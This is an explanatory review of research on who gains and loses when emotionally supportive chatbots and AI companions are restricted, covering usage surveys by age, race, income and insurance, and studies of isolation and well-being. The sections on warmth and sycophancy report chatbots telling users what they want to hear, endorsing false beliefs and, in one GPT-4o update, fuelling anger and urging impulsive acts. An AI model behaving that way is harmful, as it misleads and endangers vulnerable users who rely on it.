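# Who gains and who loses when emotionally supportive AI is restricted

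## What is being restricted, and what would it mean for the burden to fall unevenly?

Emotionally supportive AI is any chatbot that people use for comfort, company or help with their feelings, whether or not its maker sells it for that purpose. A general assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT counts when someone talks to it about a bad day. AI companions also count. These are chatbots with a lasting persona that users treat as a friend, partner or confidant, and they are offered by apps such as Replika and Character.AI. Developers, and increasingly lawmakers, now restrict this use by limiting how warm a chatbot may be, what it will discuss, how long anyone may talk to it, what it remembers, and who may use it.

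Suppose a company caps conversations at two hours a day. One user has many friends and sees a therapist every week. She occasionally reaches the cap, and when she does, she phones someone. Another user has no close friends and has been on a waiting list for counselling for months. He reaches the cap most evenings. The cap takes more time away from him than from her, but that does not mean it harms him. If the long conversations were keeping him from making friends, he may be the only one of the two who benefits. Whether more users like him are harmed or helped is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one restriction to the next.

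### The kinds of restriction

Some limits affect only a chatbot's manner. A developer can train it to be less relationship-seeking, meaning less inclined to invite a bond. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) includes under that term both human-like cues, such as humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience, and bond-building moves, such as gradual self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user. The study used five versions of one open model, ranging from formal to effusive, made by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in the model's internal activity. A developer who wants less attachment can likewise reduce the behaviour without removing it. Relationship-seeking has also been increasing, by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale across 100 models released between 2023 and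 2025.

Other limits concern content. In February 2023 Replika removed erotic role-play without notice and left the rest of the companion in place. Character.AI gave teenagers a version without romantic or mature conversation. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which compiles thirty changes to companion platforms, describes the effect of such changes as relational discontinuity. The app still works, but the user has lost something the relationship depended on, and the relationship may be unable to continue on its old terms.

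Time limits range from optional reminders to enforced caps. ChatGPT reminds all users to take a break during long sessions, as OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) describes, and users can ignore these reminders. Users under 18 could not ignore Character.AI's cap of two hours a day.

Limits on memory are easier to overlook. The companion app Chai tried showing people only the latest 14 days of their chat history, and users objected that they sometimes resumed older conversations. OpenAI lets parents switch off memory and chat history on a teenager's account. When Kirk and colleagues randomly withheld memory from some participants for four weeks, it made little difference to most outcomes. But those participants had first used the model at the start of the trial, while a Chai user may have had many months of conversation to lose.

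Rerouting sends a message to a different model from the one the user chose. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it would send conversations with signs of acute distress to slower "reasoning" models, which followed safety rules more consistently in its tests. The Decoder later reported, citing ChatGPT's head Nick Turley, that the switch happens message by message, applies to sensitive or emotional topics generally, and is apparent to users only if they ask. Of all the restrictions, this one most directly singles out people in distress, who get both the protection and the interruption.

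An age limit excludes a whole group of users. In October 2025, under legal and regulatory pressure that followed the suicide of a 14-year-old user, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats starting in late November.

Finally, a developer can withdraw a model or close an app. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed access to GPT-4o, an older model that some users described as a friend, and many users protested. Do and colleagues class that removal as ordinary product development. The companion app Soulmate closed for business reasons. Although neither was a safety measure, both are evidence of what users would lose if a developer withdrew a model or closed an app for safety reasons.

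### The harms, and the difference between warmth and sycophancy

Restrictions are meant to prevent four main harms. A user may come to depend on the chatbot, spend less time with other people because of it, have a delusion reinforced by it, or turn to it in a suicidal crisis that it handles badly. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, about 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These groups overlap, and OpenAI cautions that conversations this rare are hard to count. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) addresses danger that builds up slowly.

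Displacement is even slower and may not show up in a chat log. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through reduced human interaction, but this association may not be causal.

Signs of serious trouble are rare in OpenAI's figures, but a general limit, such as a break reminder or a cooler tone, applies to every user. Most of the people it affects are therefore not the people it is meant to protect.

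The effects of a restriction depend heavily on whether it reduces warmth or sycophancy. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines warmth as the degree to which a model's answers lead people to infer good intentions, friendliness and trustworthiness. Sycophancy is telling people what they want to hear, and it includes much more than compliments. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive acts. The company began rolling it back within days.

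A friend can be warm and still disagree, but in language models warmth and sycophancy tend to occur together. Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models to answer more warmly, then asked them factual questions. Wrong answers rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. The warmer models also endorsed users' false beliefs more often. Three of the models mostly kept their accuracy when trained to be cold instead, so retraining itself probably did not cause the increase in errors. The test questions had checkable answers, unlike a conversation about a divorce, and Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that every way of adding warmth has these effects.

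Some evidence suggests that developers could separate warmth from sycophancy. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked 877 people to rate conversations between chatbots and users. Ratings of sycophancy divided into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Overall sycophancy correlated with perceived empathy, which makes it harder to have one without the other, but raters tended to view the excited chatbots favorably and the obsequious ones unfavorably. When OpenAI added small friendly touches to GPT-5, it said that its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* remarked that the company had not explained how praising a user's input differs from sycophancy.

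Who bears the burden depends on whether a developer removes only sycophancy or all warmth. Lonely users lose false agreement in either case, but they lose comfort only if the developer removes all warmth.

### Averages, groups and the parts of a burden

A measure's distributional effect is how its gains and losses are spread across groups of people, as opposed to their average. A treatment effect is heterogeneous when the same measure affects people differently. If a cap leaves nine users slightly better off and one much worse off, the average change can be zero, and a trial that reported only the average would show no effect.

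People's responses varied in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues. About 45% of participants came to both like the AI more and want it more, while about 18% came to like it less and want it less. Another 14% liked it more without wanting it more, and 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of dependency. But each participant used only one version of the AI, so we can't tell from these results how any one person would have fared with a less warm version. To find that out, a trial has to compare groups, such as isolated and well-connected people, under both conditions.

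Even a restriction that did exactly the same thing to every user could burden groups unevenly, because some groups contain more users. Four things settle how heavy the burden on a group is: how many of its members use the AI this way, what the AI was doing for them or to them, what the change itself costs them, and what they have instead. The cost of the change covers such things as grief or a lost history of conversations, which are separate from the support that the AI used to give. Roughly:

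*average burden on a group = share who use the AI this way × (what it gave them + what the change costs them − what they get from the alternatives)*

If the AI was doing a group more harm than good, the group may gain from a limit even if the transition is painful. A limit may also hurt a group's users badly but have little effect on the group's average, if few of its members use chatbots for support.

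How much someone benefits from an AI companion depends on what it is compared with. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) judges harm against both a world without the companion and a world with a more responsibly designed one. A user can be better off with the present companion than with none, yet worse off than with a better one. That user would gain from a good redesign but lose from a ban. The paper also lists unequal well-being as a harm in its own right, as some egalitarians hold. On that view, there is a reason to object to a restriction that makes the worst-off people even worse off, even if it raises average well-being.

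### Isolated, poor and underserved people

Arguments about uneven burdens often treat three groups as one. An isolated user has few or weak offline relationships. A poor user lacks money. An underserved user cannot readily get human mental health care because of cost, distance, waiting time, stigma or lack of insurance. These problems can lead to one another, as when poverty makes therapy unaffordable or untreated depression leads people to lose friends. But a well-paid engineer who has just moved abroad may have excellent insurance and know nobody, while a cleaner with a large, close family may have no way to see a therapist. If emotionally supportive AI were restricted, the engineer would lose company, while the cleaner might lose a private place to talk through a panic attack. A limit that users can avoid by paying for a subscription would fall on poor users whether or not they are isolated.

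Isolation also differs from loneliness, the feeling of lacking connection. Kirk and colleagues measured social connectedness and loneliness on separate scales, but the answers were correlated closely enough that a statistical analysis grouped both under a single factor, social health.

The people who set the rules can see hardly any of this. When Do and colleagues rated how vulnerable the users affected by each change were, they counted only what anyone could establish independently of the reaction, such as whether an app was made for children or for mental health. They note that nobody can generally know beforehand which of a platform's users are lonely or isolated. A developer can estimate a user's age but has no comparable way to tell whether that user has friends.

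### Two opposite expectations

The question of whether isolated people gain or lose most from a communication technology predates chatbots. Robert Kraut and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied it in the 1990s by giving Pittsburgh families a computer and internet access. *Internet paradox* (1998) followed 169 people in 73 households through their first one to two years online. They used the internet heavily to communicate, but those who used it more talked less with their families, their social circles shrank, and they became lonelier and more depressed.

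*Internet Paradox Revisited*, the group's 2002 follow-up, found that the damage had dissipated after three years. The researchers also surveyed a new sample of people who had recently bought a computer or a television, and compared two hypotheses that Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues explain in *Internet Evolution and Social Impact*. Under the social compensation hypothesis, people who are introverted or lack support gain most, because they can find connections online that they lack nearby, while people with good relationships risk trading strong ties for weaker ones. Under the rich-get-richer hypothesis, sociable and well-supported people gain most, because they have the skills and contacts to use a new channel.

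The results favoured the rich-get-richer hypothesis. Extraverts who used the internet more became less lonely and gained self-esteem, while introverts showed the opposite pattern. This would be a stark heterogeneous treatment effect if internet use caused it. The researchers had offered free internet service to a random half of the computer buyers, but 84% of the other half got online by themselves within six months, so the study could only compare people who chose to use the internet more or less. The evidence on social support was also weaker than the headline suggests, since only family communication and computer skill differed significantly, both in favour of the well supported. Neither introversion nor poverty is the same as isolation. A separate study, *The Impact of Internet use on the Other Side*, examined the question across the digital divide.

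Research on AI has taken up both hypotheses. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that people with smaller social networks were more likely to go to chatbots for companionship, though the association was very small (a coefficient of −0.03). This only partly supports social compensation, because people who turn to chatbots more may not gain more from them. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) makes the opposing case that people who are secure in their relationships are freer to explore an unfamiliar kind of partner. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) cites earlier research on both sides. Some of it finds that AI relieves momentary loneliness in isolated people, and some finds that heavy, dependent use can displace human contact, particularly for those who already have little of it.

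The analogy with the early internet is imperfect because the internet of 1998 mostly connected people to each other, and a shy user needed some social skill to benefit. A chatbot answers anyone, at any hour. That removes one reason to expect the socially rich to get richer, but also the most hopeful part of social compensation, in which the shy user ends up with more friends.

If the social compensation hypothesis holds for chatbots, restriction is doubly hard on isolated people, who benefit most from the AI and have the least to replace it with. If the rich-get-richer hypothesis holds instead, the AI gives them little or harms them, and a limit may help them. Even then, they would have to adjust with few people around to help.

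## Who relies on AI for emotional support?

How much a restriction affects a group depends partly on how many of its members use chatbots for support. About half of the 5,119 US adults the Pew Research Center surveyed in February 2026 said they never used a chatbot for anything (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*).

### How many people use it

In the same survey, 10% of adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% said they used them for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*.

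British figures look much higher. Kirk and colleagues surveyed the 2,028 participants in their trial, a census-representative sample of UK adults, before it began. In the past year, 33% said they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily.

Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the questions. Pew listed emotional support and companionship as separate uses, while Kirk and colleagues combined them, added social interaction, and counted anyone who had done any of these things even once in a year. Their participants had also agreed to talk to an AI every weekday for a month, or at least to take part in research on the subject, which people who dislike chatbots may be less willing to do. The British figure for weekly use is close to Pew's one in ten.

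Most people who seek emotional support from AI use general assistants. Of the British adults who had sought company or support from AI, 68% had used a general-purpose product such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used one designed for companionship. A law that covers only companion apps would therefore miss most of these people, while a change in how ChatGPT talks to users would affect many of them.

Survey results for young people vary even more. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Pew found that only 7% of Americans aged 18 to 29 used chatbots for companionship. Differences between countries may explain some of the gap. Young people in the United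 States, Canada and Britain were the least interested in AI of those Gallup surveyed, and they were about half as likely as those in Brazil to use it daily.

*Synthetic companionship in an age of disconnection* (Gill) cites a 2025 survey by the advocacy group Common Sense Media in which just over half of American teenagers used AI companions at least a few times a month and 13% used them daily. *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026) reports Pew's finding that 12% use AI for emotional support or advice. These figures can both be right, because teenagers also use companions for schoolwork, fitness and gaming strategy. The number who use companions is therefore a poor measure of how many want comfort from them.

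*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21, drawn from a nationally representative panel run by RAND, a research organisation. About 19% said they had sought a chatbot's advice about their mental health when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13% a year earlier, when the question was worded slightly differently. Nearly two-thirds of these users had told nobody. Parents and doctors may therefore not know that a young person relied on this support, or notice when a restriction takes it away.

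### Occasional and heavy users

Far fewer people rely on AI than have tried it. In a survey of young people by McBain and colleagues, 43% of those who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot did so at least monthly, or about one in twelve of all respondents. Roughly 1% of all respondents did so daily or almost daily.

Developers' records show a similar concentration. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran automated classifiers over more than three million conversations and found that a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones. In *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025), McCain and colleagues at Anthropic classified 2.9% of conversations with Claude as emotional or personal in purpose. Companionship and role-play together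 made up less than 0.5% of conversations.

These percentages are shares of conversations, while the surveys measure shares of people. Someone who has a hundred conversations with Claude about spreadsheets and one about a divorce has used it for support, but in only about 1% of their conversations. So even if the figure is 2.9%, a much larger share of users could have sought support at some point. Many people also use Claude for work, so its figures may not apply to ChatGPT, let alone Replika. Chat logs are the best evidence of what people do with chatbots, but they don't record users' income, insurance or friendships.

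A two-hour cap would affect almost no occasional users, but a colder tone would affect even people who ask for comfort twice a year.

### Age, sex, race and place

Age makes the largest difference in these surveys. One in five Americans under 30 uses chatbots for emotional support, compared with 13% of those aged 30 to 49, 4% of those aged 50 to 64 and 2% of those over 65, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*. The gap between the youngest and oldest groups is tenfold partly because about three-quarters of people over 65 never use chatbots. Among chatbot users, roughly one in twelve people over 65 seeks emotional support, compared with at most about a third of those under 30. Few people over 65 therefore have an AI companion to lose, although an elderly widow living alone may be many people's idea of someone who needs one.

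*Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49 in October 2025. Participants reported on how many days in a typical week they used AI tools "to discuss or deal with your mental health concerns". About 35% did so on at least one day. The researchers classed 5.5% as heavy users, who did so either every day, for at least half an hour on five or six days a week, or for at least an hour on three or four days. The odds of heavy use were nearly twice as high for people in their forties as for people aged 18 to 29, and age limits meant to protect teenagers do not cover either group.

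In the survey by McBain and colleagues, the odds of having asked a chatbot for mental health advice were about twice as high for girls and young women as for boys and young men. Ueda and colleagues found no difference between men and women.

The evidence on race comes mostly from the United States. The health policy research organisation KFF (2026) polled 1,343 US adults in February and March and found that 16% had used AI for information or advice about their mental health in the past year, including 21% of Black adults, 19% of Hispanic adults and 12% of White adults. KFF found no such gap for physical health, so a general enthusiasm for AI probably does not explain the difference. After adjusting for income, education and symptoms, Ueda and colleagues found that Black respondents had about twice the odds of White respondents of using AI for mental health support. They did not adjust for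 insurance, and KFF notes that race, age and insurance overlap.

Among people aged 12 to 21, McBain and colleagues found no significant difference between Black and White respondents in whether they had ever sought this advice. Among those who had, the odds of seeking it at least monthly were more than five times as high for Black users as for White users. That estimate rests on 16 Black users, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 21 times, so it supports little beyond the case for a larger survey.

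Limited evidence shows no gap between rural and urban young people in asking chatbots for mental health advice. Those in metropolitan areas had 1.09 times the odds of those elsewhere of having done so, with an uncertainty range from about half to double. Only 22 users in the sample lived outside a metropolitan area, so the study could easily have missed a substantial difference in either direction.

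There is even less evidence on disability and sexuality. Neither McBain and colleagues nor Ueda and colleagues broke their results down by either. KFF has reported why LGBT adults turn to social media for health information, but that doesn't show how many turn to AI for comfort. Gill cites studies of autistic boys and boys with ADHD who use an AI companion to rehearse difficult encounters or as a buffer against rejection. A restriction might interrupt this use, but the studies don't show how common it is.

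### Over-represented groups and missing people

A group can be over-represented among heavy users and still be a minority of them. In the survey by Ueda and colleagues, the odds of being a heavy user were 2.8 times as high for Black respondents as for White respondents, but Black respondents made up only 13.5% of the sample. If that ratio held across the whole sample, a little over a quarter of the heavy users would be Black.

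A cap on heavy use meant to protect suicidal people would apply mostly to people who had reported no suicidal thoughts in the past year. Respondents who had reported such thoughts had 2.4 times the odds of heavy use, but they made up 18% of the sample, so they would account for roughly a third of heavy users. The cap would also miss the roughly nine in ten of them who did not use AI heavily. These are rough estimates from adjusted odds and only 99 heavy users, but even large errors would not reverse either conclusion.

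A second difficulty is that some people never enter the sample, because much of what researchers know about attachment to AI comes from users who write about it online. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 posts from a Reddit community of more than 27,000 members devoted to relationships with AI. The researchers could get only the top-ranked posts through Reddit's interface, and they had no demographic information because Reddit's users are pseudonymous. Such posts are valuable for learning what a relationship with a chatbot can be like, but they cannot show whether the typical chatbot user is poor, old or alone. They also leave out everyone who talks to a chatbot without telling anyone, as most of the young users in the RAND survey did.

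Paid online panels such as Prolific and CloudResearch's Connect are better because researchers can set quotas. Ueda and colleagues used Connect and matched their sample to the population by sex, age, race and ethnicity. They did not set quotas for education or income, and 62% of their respondents had a college degree. Seven in ten had ever seen a mental health professional. In a typical week, 35% used AI for mental health support, which is higher than even the 28% of under-30s who told KFF they had done so at any time in the past year. Different wording may explain some of the gap, but the makeup of the panel probably explains a good deal too, since its members spend their spare time answering questions on a computer. Ueda and colleagues warn against treating their figures as national estimates.

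This bias may hide a difference between rich and poor. Online panels leave out poor people who lack a working device, an internet connection or some ease with computers, and these people are also the least likely to use a chatbot. The panels may therefore overstate how exposed poor people are to restrictions. KFF's polls reduce this problem by drawing random samples of addresses, reaching some people through prepaid mobile numbers and offering interviews by telephone and in Spanish.

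### Isolated users

In the Gallup survey, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, and those with online-only friends were more likely to use AI for companionship. Gallup could not tell whether loneliness led them to AI, AI made them lonelier, or something else caused both.

Most of the young people who used AI for company also had a strong in-person friendship. About 93% of Gallup's respondents had at least one such friendship, and 33% used an AI companion. Even if everyone in the remaining 7% used an AI companion, they would make up only about a fifth of users.

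Among American adults, isolation barely predicts use of AI for mental health support. Ueda and colleagues asked people how many friends they felt close to and could confide in, and 15% answered none. Those respondents had slightly lower odds of using AI for mental health support and slightly higher odds of heavy use, but neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers adjusted for depression, anxiety and the lack of a partner, which may have hidden some of isolation's effect. Still, *The Rise of AI Companions* also found only a very small association between small social networks and companion use.

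Gill cites a 2025 survey by the British charity Internet Matters in which a quarter of vulnerable children said they used chatbots because they had no one else to talk to, compared with 9% of all children. Not all vulnerable children are isolated, but those who gave this answer were describing isolation. On these figures, isolated users are a small minority, and a restriction might matter a great deal to them.

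### Poor users

There is no comparable sign that poor people use AI more. In May 2026 KFF (2026) asked 2,480 US adults how often they used AI for any health information. About three in ten used it at least monthly, and this share was similar across income and education groups, although KFF's summary describes such use as more common among people with higher incomes. KFF didn't break down mental health use by income, but Ueda and colleagues did. They found that people in households earning under $40,000 had almost exactly the same odds of use as those in households earning $125,000 or more. People outside the workforce, including students, homemakers and the unemployed, had half the odds of those in it.

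Poor people do differ in their reasons for using AI. Among adults who had used it for health information, 32% of those with household incomes below $40,000 said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason, compared with 19% overall. These figures cover physical as well as mental health.

Most of the world's poor people live in countries where researchers have not run these surveys. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI adoption probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, while it exceeds 50% in some countries. For now, restrictions on chatbots can directly affect only a small share of people in many of the poorest places.

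### Underserved users

Of all the measures of disadvantage, lack of insurance shows the widest gap. KFF found that 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year, against 14% of insured adults. As with race, there was no such gap in AI use for physical health. Uninsured people tend to be younger, which would raise their use in any case, and KFF did not separate the two effects. Given the overall rate of 16%, these figures imply that uninsured people were a minority of those using AI for their mental health, roughly a quarter, though rounding makes that share uncertain.

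Young adults also report trouble getting care. Among people under 30 who had used AI for health information, 38% said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment, compared with 6% of users aged 50 and over.

Other results seem to point the opposite way, with more AI use among people who have received care. In the RAND survey, young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health had almost twice the odds of having asked a chatbot for advice. Ueda and colleagues found that adults who were seeing a mental health professional had about twice the odds of using AI as those who had never seen one, and the odds were nearly as high for adults who had seen one in the past.

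Need probably explains much of the contradiction. Someone with panic attacks has a reason both to see a therapist and to ask a chatbot, while many people who have never had counselling have never wanted it. Ueda and colleagues adjusted for current symptoms, but they used a four-question screening test, which measures need only crudely. Former patients are the hardest group to interpret. Among AI users who had once had counselling but no longer did, 35% said they had seen professionals less often since they began using AI, compared with 16% of those still in treatment. Some may have stopped counselling because they found the chatbot good enough, while others may have run out of money or sessions and then turned to it. A restriction would send the first group back to professional care that was still available to them, but leave the second group with neither a professional nor a chatbot.

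## Do isolated users fare better or worse with AI companions than other users?

Isolated people seem to be a small minority of those who use AI for support, but a restriction could affect them more than anyone else, depending on what their AI companions do for them. Much of the evidence comes from studies that observe people who already chose to use a companion, rather than assigning people to use one or go without.

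These studies often find that isolated people use companions differently, but that does not show whether they gain or lose more. To find out, researchers have to test whether isolation is a moderator, meaning a trait that changes the effect of chatting with a companion. Social compensation predicts that isolated people gain most, and the rich-get-richer hypothesis predicts that they gain least, so both treat isolation as a moderator. If chatting had the same effect on everyone, isolation would not be a moderator, even if isolated people chatted twice as much.

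### What users say they gain

In a 2024 survey by Bethanie Maples and colleagues of 1,006 students who used Replika, about 3%, or some 30 people, volunteered that the app had halted their suicidal thoughts. If they were right, removing the app at the wrong moment could have led to deaths. But suicidal crises often pass, and the survey had no comparison group, so it can't show what would have happened to these students without Replika or whether isolated students gained more than others. The students surveyed were lonelier than typical students but reported high social support, so many were probably lonely without being isolated.

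In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 adults in Australia who used role-play companions. Some described the companion as a stand-in for people who were unavailable or unreliable. One anxious user found it calming that the companion could draw on their earlier conversations, because this reconnected the user with a time when they had felt better. Limiting the companion's memory would take away this comfort. The researchers excluded anyone with a serious mental health condition or in psychiatric treatment, so the interviews leave out some of the people who might gain or lose most.

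*The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots. About 7% had started in order to improve their social skills and 12% for companionship, while curiosity and entertainment were much more common reasons. One part of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* analysed reviews of companion apps and found a correlation suggesting that the apps relieve loneliness.

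Most of this evidence leaves out people who tried a companion and gave it up. Liu and colleagues, for example, accepted only people who had used one at least weekly for a month. That requirement probably excluded people who found it useless, and it may also have excluded people who had made friends and no longer needed it.

### Lower well-being among people who seek companionship

The most detailed evidence on isolation comes from *The Rise of AI Companions*, published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2026 as *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*. Yutong Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month, 237 of whom also donated their chat histories. They measured social networks by asking how many relatives and how many friends each person felt at ease with and could talk to about private matters.

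About 12% of participants said companionship was their main reason for using chatbots. These people had lower well-being than other users (a coefficient of −0.48), and the gap was wider among those who used chatbots more intensively or disclosed more about themselves. A larger group, about half of participants, used words such as "friend" or "partner" when asked to describe their relationship with their chatbot. This group also had lower well-being, but the gap did not grow with intensity or disclosure.

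People with small social networks were slightly more likely to seek companionship from chatbots. They were also more willing to tell chatbots personal things, but they did not use them more intensively.

Yutong Zhang and colleagues tested whether the link between AI companionship and lower well-being depends on how many close friends and relatives a person has, which few other researchers have done. They found no evidence that the link was stronger or weaker for isolated people (an interaction of 0.07, p = 0.51). These figures imply a margin of error of about 0.2 in either direction, so the study could have missed a real difference.

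Network size did interact with intensity of use (−0.11). Among people who used chatbots intensively, having more close friends and relatives made less difference to well-being. The researchers suggest that heavy use may weaken the benefits people normally get from human relationships. But the same interaction also means that the association between heavy use and well-being was more favorable among people with small networks than among people with large ones, as social compensation predicts.

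News coverage gave the opposite impression. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), an article from the university's institute for human-centred AI, reports that intense use by people with smaller social networks correlated with poor well-being. People with few close relationships did tend to have lower well-being, but the interaction shows that this gap was narrower among heavy users.

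This is weak support for social compensation because of how the researchers measured intensity. Only two of the seven questions were about behaviour (how many chatbots people felt at ease with and how long they chatted each day). The others asked, for example, whether chatting was part of their routine and whether they were proud to tell people about it. A cheerful person who enjoys a hobby might score high on both pride and well-being, whether or not the hobby improves their well-being. In the donated chats, the positive link between intensity and well-being disappeared, although heavy users were less likely to donate. Of the five questions about attitudes and routine, people agreed most strongly that they would be sorry if the chatbots were no longer available.

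### Which came first?

*Scientists observe "striking" link between social AI chatbots and psychological distress* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which people who used social chatbots were more distressed than people who did not. The chatbots may have caused the distress, but lonely people have an obvious reason to look for a companion, so their distress may have come before the chatbot.

An invented example shows how large the problem can be. Suppose companions have no effect on anyone's well-being. Out of 1,000 chatbot users, 200 are lonely and score 3 on a seven-point scale of well-being, while the other 800 score 5. Half of the lonely users and a tenth of the others use the chatbot for companionship. The companionship users will then average about 3.9 and everyone else about 4.8. Now suppose companionship raises each companionship user's score by half a point. They will still average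 only 4.4, and a survey would still show lower well-being among companionship users.

Three of the six questions Yutong Zhang and colleagues used to measure well-being were about loneliness, social support and belonging, so people with few relationships would tend to score low whatever they did with a chatbot. The team adjusted for age, gender, relationship status and how long people had used Character.AI, but two single people of the same age can differ greatly in how lonely they were when they signed up. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out reverse causation.

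Timing can also make companions look more helpful than they are. People may open a companion app when they feel worst, and most bad moments pass. Someone who feels better an hour later may credit the chatbot with an improvement that would have happened anyway.

### Following the same people over time

Researchers can reduce this problem by surveying people more than once. For *Living with AI Companions*, Yutong Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Most of the others had left the online panel. People with higher well-being and people who used chatbots intensively were less likely to return, and the data limited how well the researchers could correct for this.

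How heavily people used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their well-being a year later, after adjusting for their initial well-being and their chatbot use at the second survey. People who were heavily engaged with chatbots at the second survey had lower well-being. They also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for much of the link. The effect through reduced in-person contact was small, with each standard deviation of higher engagement associated with well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower.

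The researchers asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, so they could not tell whether chatbot use or the loss of contact came first. A breakup between the two surveys, for example, could lead someone to see fewer people, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more. The researchers also did not test whether isolated users fared differently from other users, but they list offline social support among the factors future studies should examine.

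A companion can also become more important to someone over time. Among the 331 people still using chatbots at the second survey, the number who described them in terms of companionship had risen from 173 to 217. Some people who start using chatbots for entertainment may therefore lose a relationship when chatbots are restricted.

More frequent surveys make it easier to see what changes first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. At least one survey was answered by 2,149 people, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, and in each survey between 26% and 30% of respondents had recently used chatbots for social purposes. These purposes included asking for advice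 on life decisions, so the study was not limited to people with AI companions.

Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, which is direct evidence that loneliness can come first. But when people's chatbot use increased, they tended to feel more isolated at the next survey. This evidence of harm comes from a single question about emotional isolation. When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict feeling less connected. They describe their analyses as exploratory.

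Neither finding shows whether the same amount of use is worse for an isolated person, and both concern how people felt, not how many friends they had. But if loneliness leads people to chat more, and chatting more makes anyone a little lonelier, people who start out lonely will be harmed more overall, even if each conversation harms them no more than it harms anyone else.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also tried to separate cause from effect in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, which combined an analysis of social media with interviews. They compared Replika users on Reddit with similar people over time, according to *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, from the Finnish research institute HIIT. The Replika users' posts were increasingly about relationships, but also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts.

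The interviews suggest a reason to doubt HIIT's claim that this is some of the first long-term causal evidence. The 18 companion users interviewed often said they had turned to AI when they were lonely or grieving, or when a relationship broke down. A bereavement can lead someone to download Replika and also make their posts sadder that month. Comparing them with someone who seemed similar beforehand doesn't remove the effect of the bereavement, because the other person was not bereaved.

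### Lonely users are not all alike

Liu and colleagues found only a faint correlation between the length of people's chatbot conversations and their loneliness, and it was no longer significant once they accounted for personality, social networks and problematic use. If loneliness and chatbot use strongly reinforced each other, the correlation should be much stronger. People with smaller social networks were lonelier, as were people who showed signs of problematic use, such as losing control over their use or feeling bad when the chatbot was unavailable.

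Liu and colleagues looked for moderators but reported no interaction between network size and session length. However, longer sessions were associated with slightly more loneliness among people who especially valued the company of someone close to them, but not among people who valued it less. The researchers suggest that the first group may feel that time with a chatbot is time away from someone they care about. If so, a person with nobody close has less to miss, as social compensation would predict. But this interaction was barely significant (p = 0.049) in an exploratory analysis, so it may well be a fluke.

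The same survey is better known for dividing users into seven types. "Fulfilled dependent users", who made up 18% of the sample, had long sessions and many signs of problematic use, but were less lonely than average and reported that chatbots had improved their social lives. "Lonely moderate users", who made up 14%, had similar signs of problematic use but were very lonely and preferred chatbots to people. The researchers used loneliness as one of the measures for sorting people into types, so some types were bound to be lonelier than others, and the contrast doesn't show that the same habit helped some people and harmed others. The types also overlapped heavily, scoring −0.04 on a standard test of how distinct they were, where 1 means fully separate and 0 means that people sit on the border between types.

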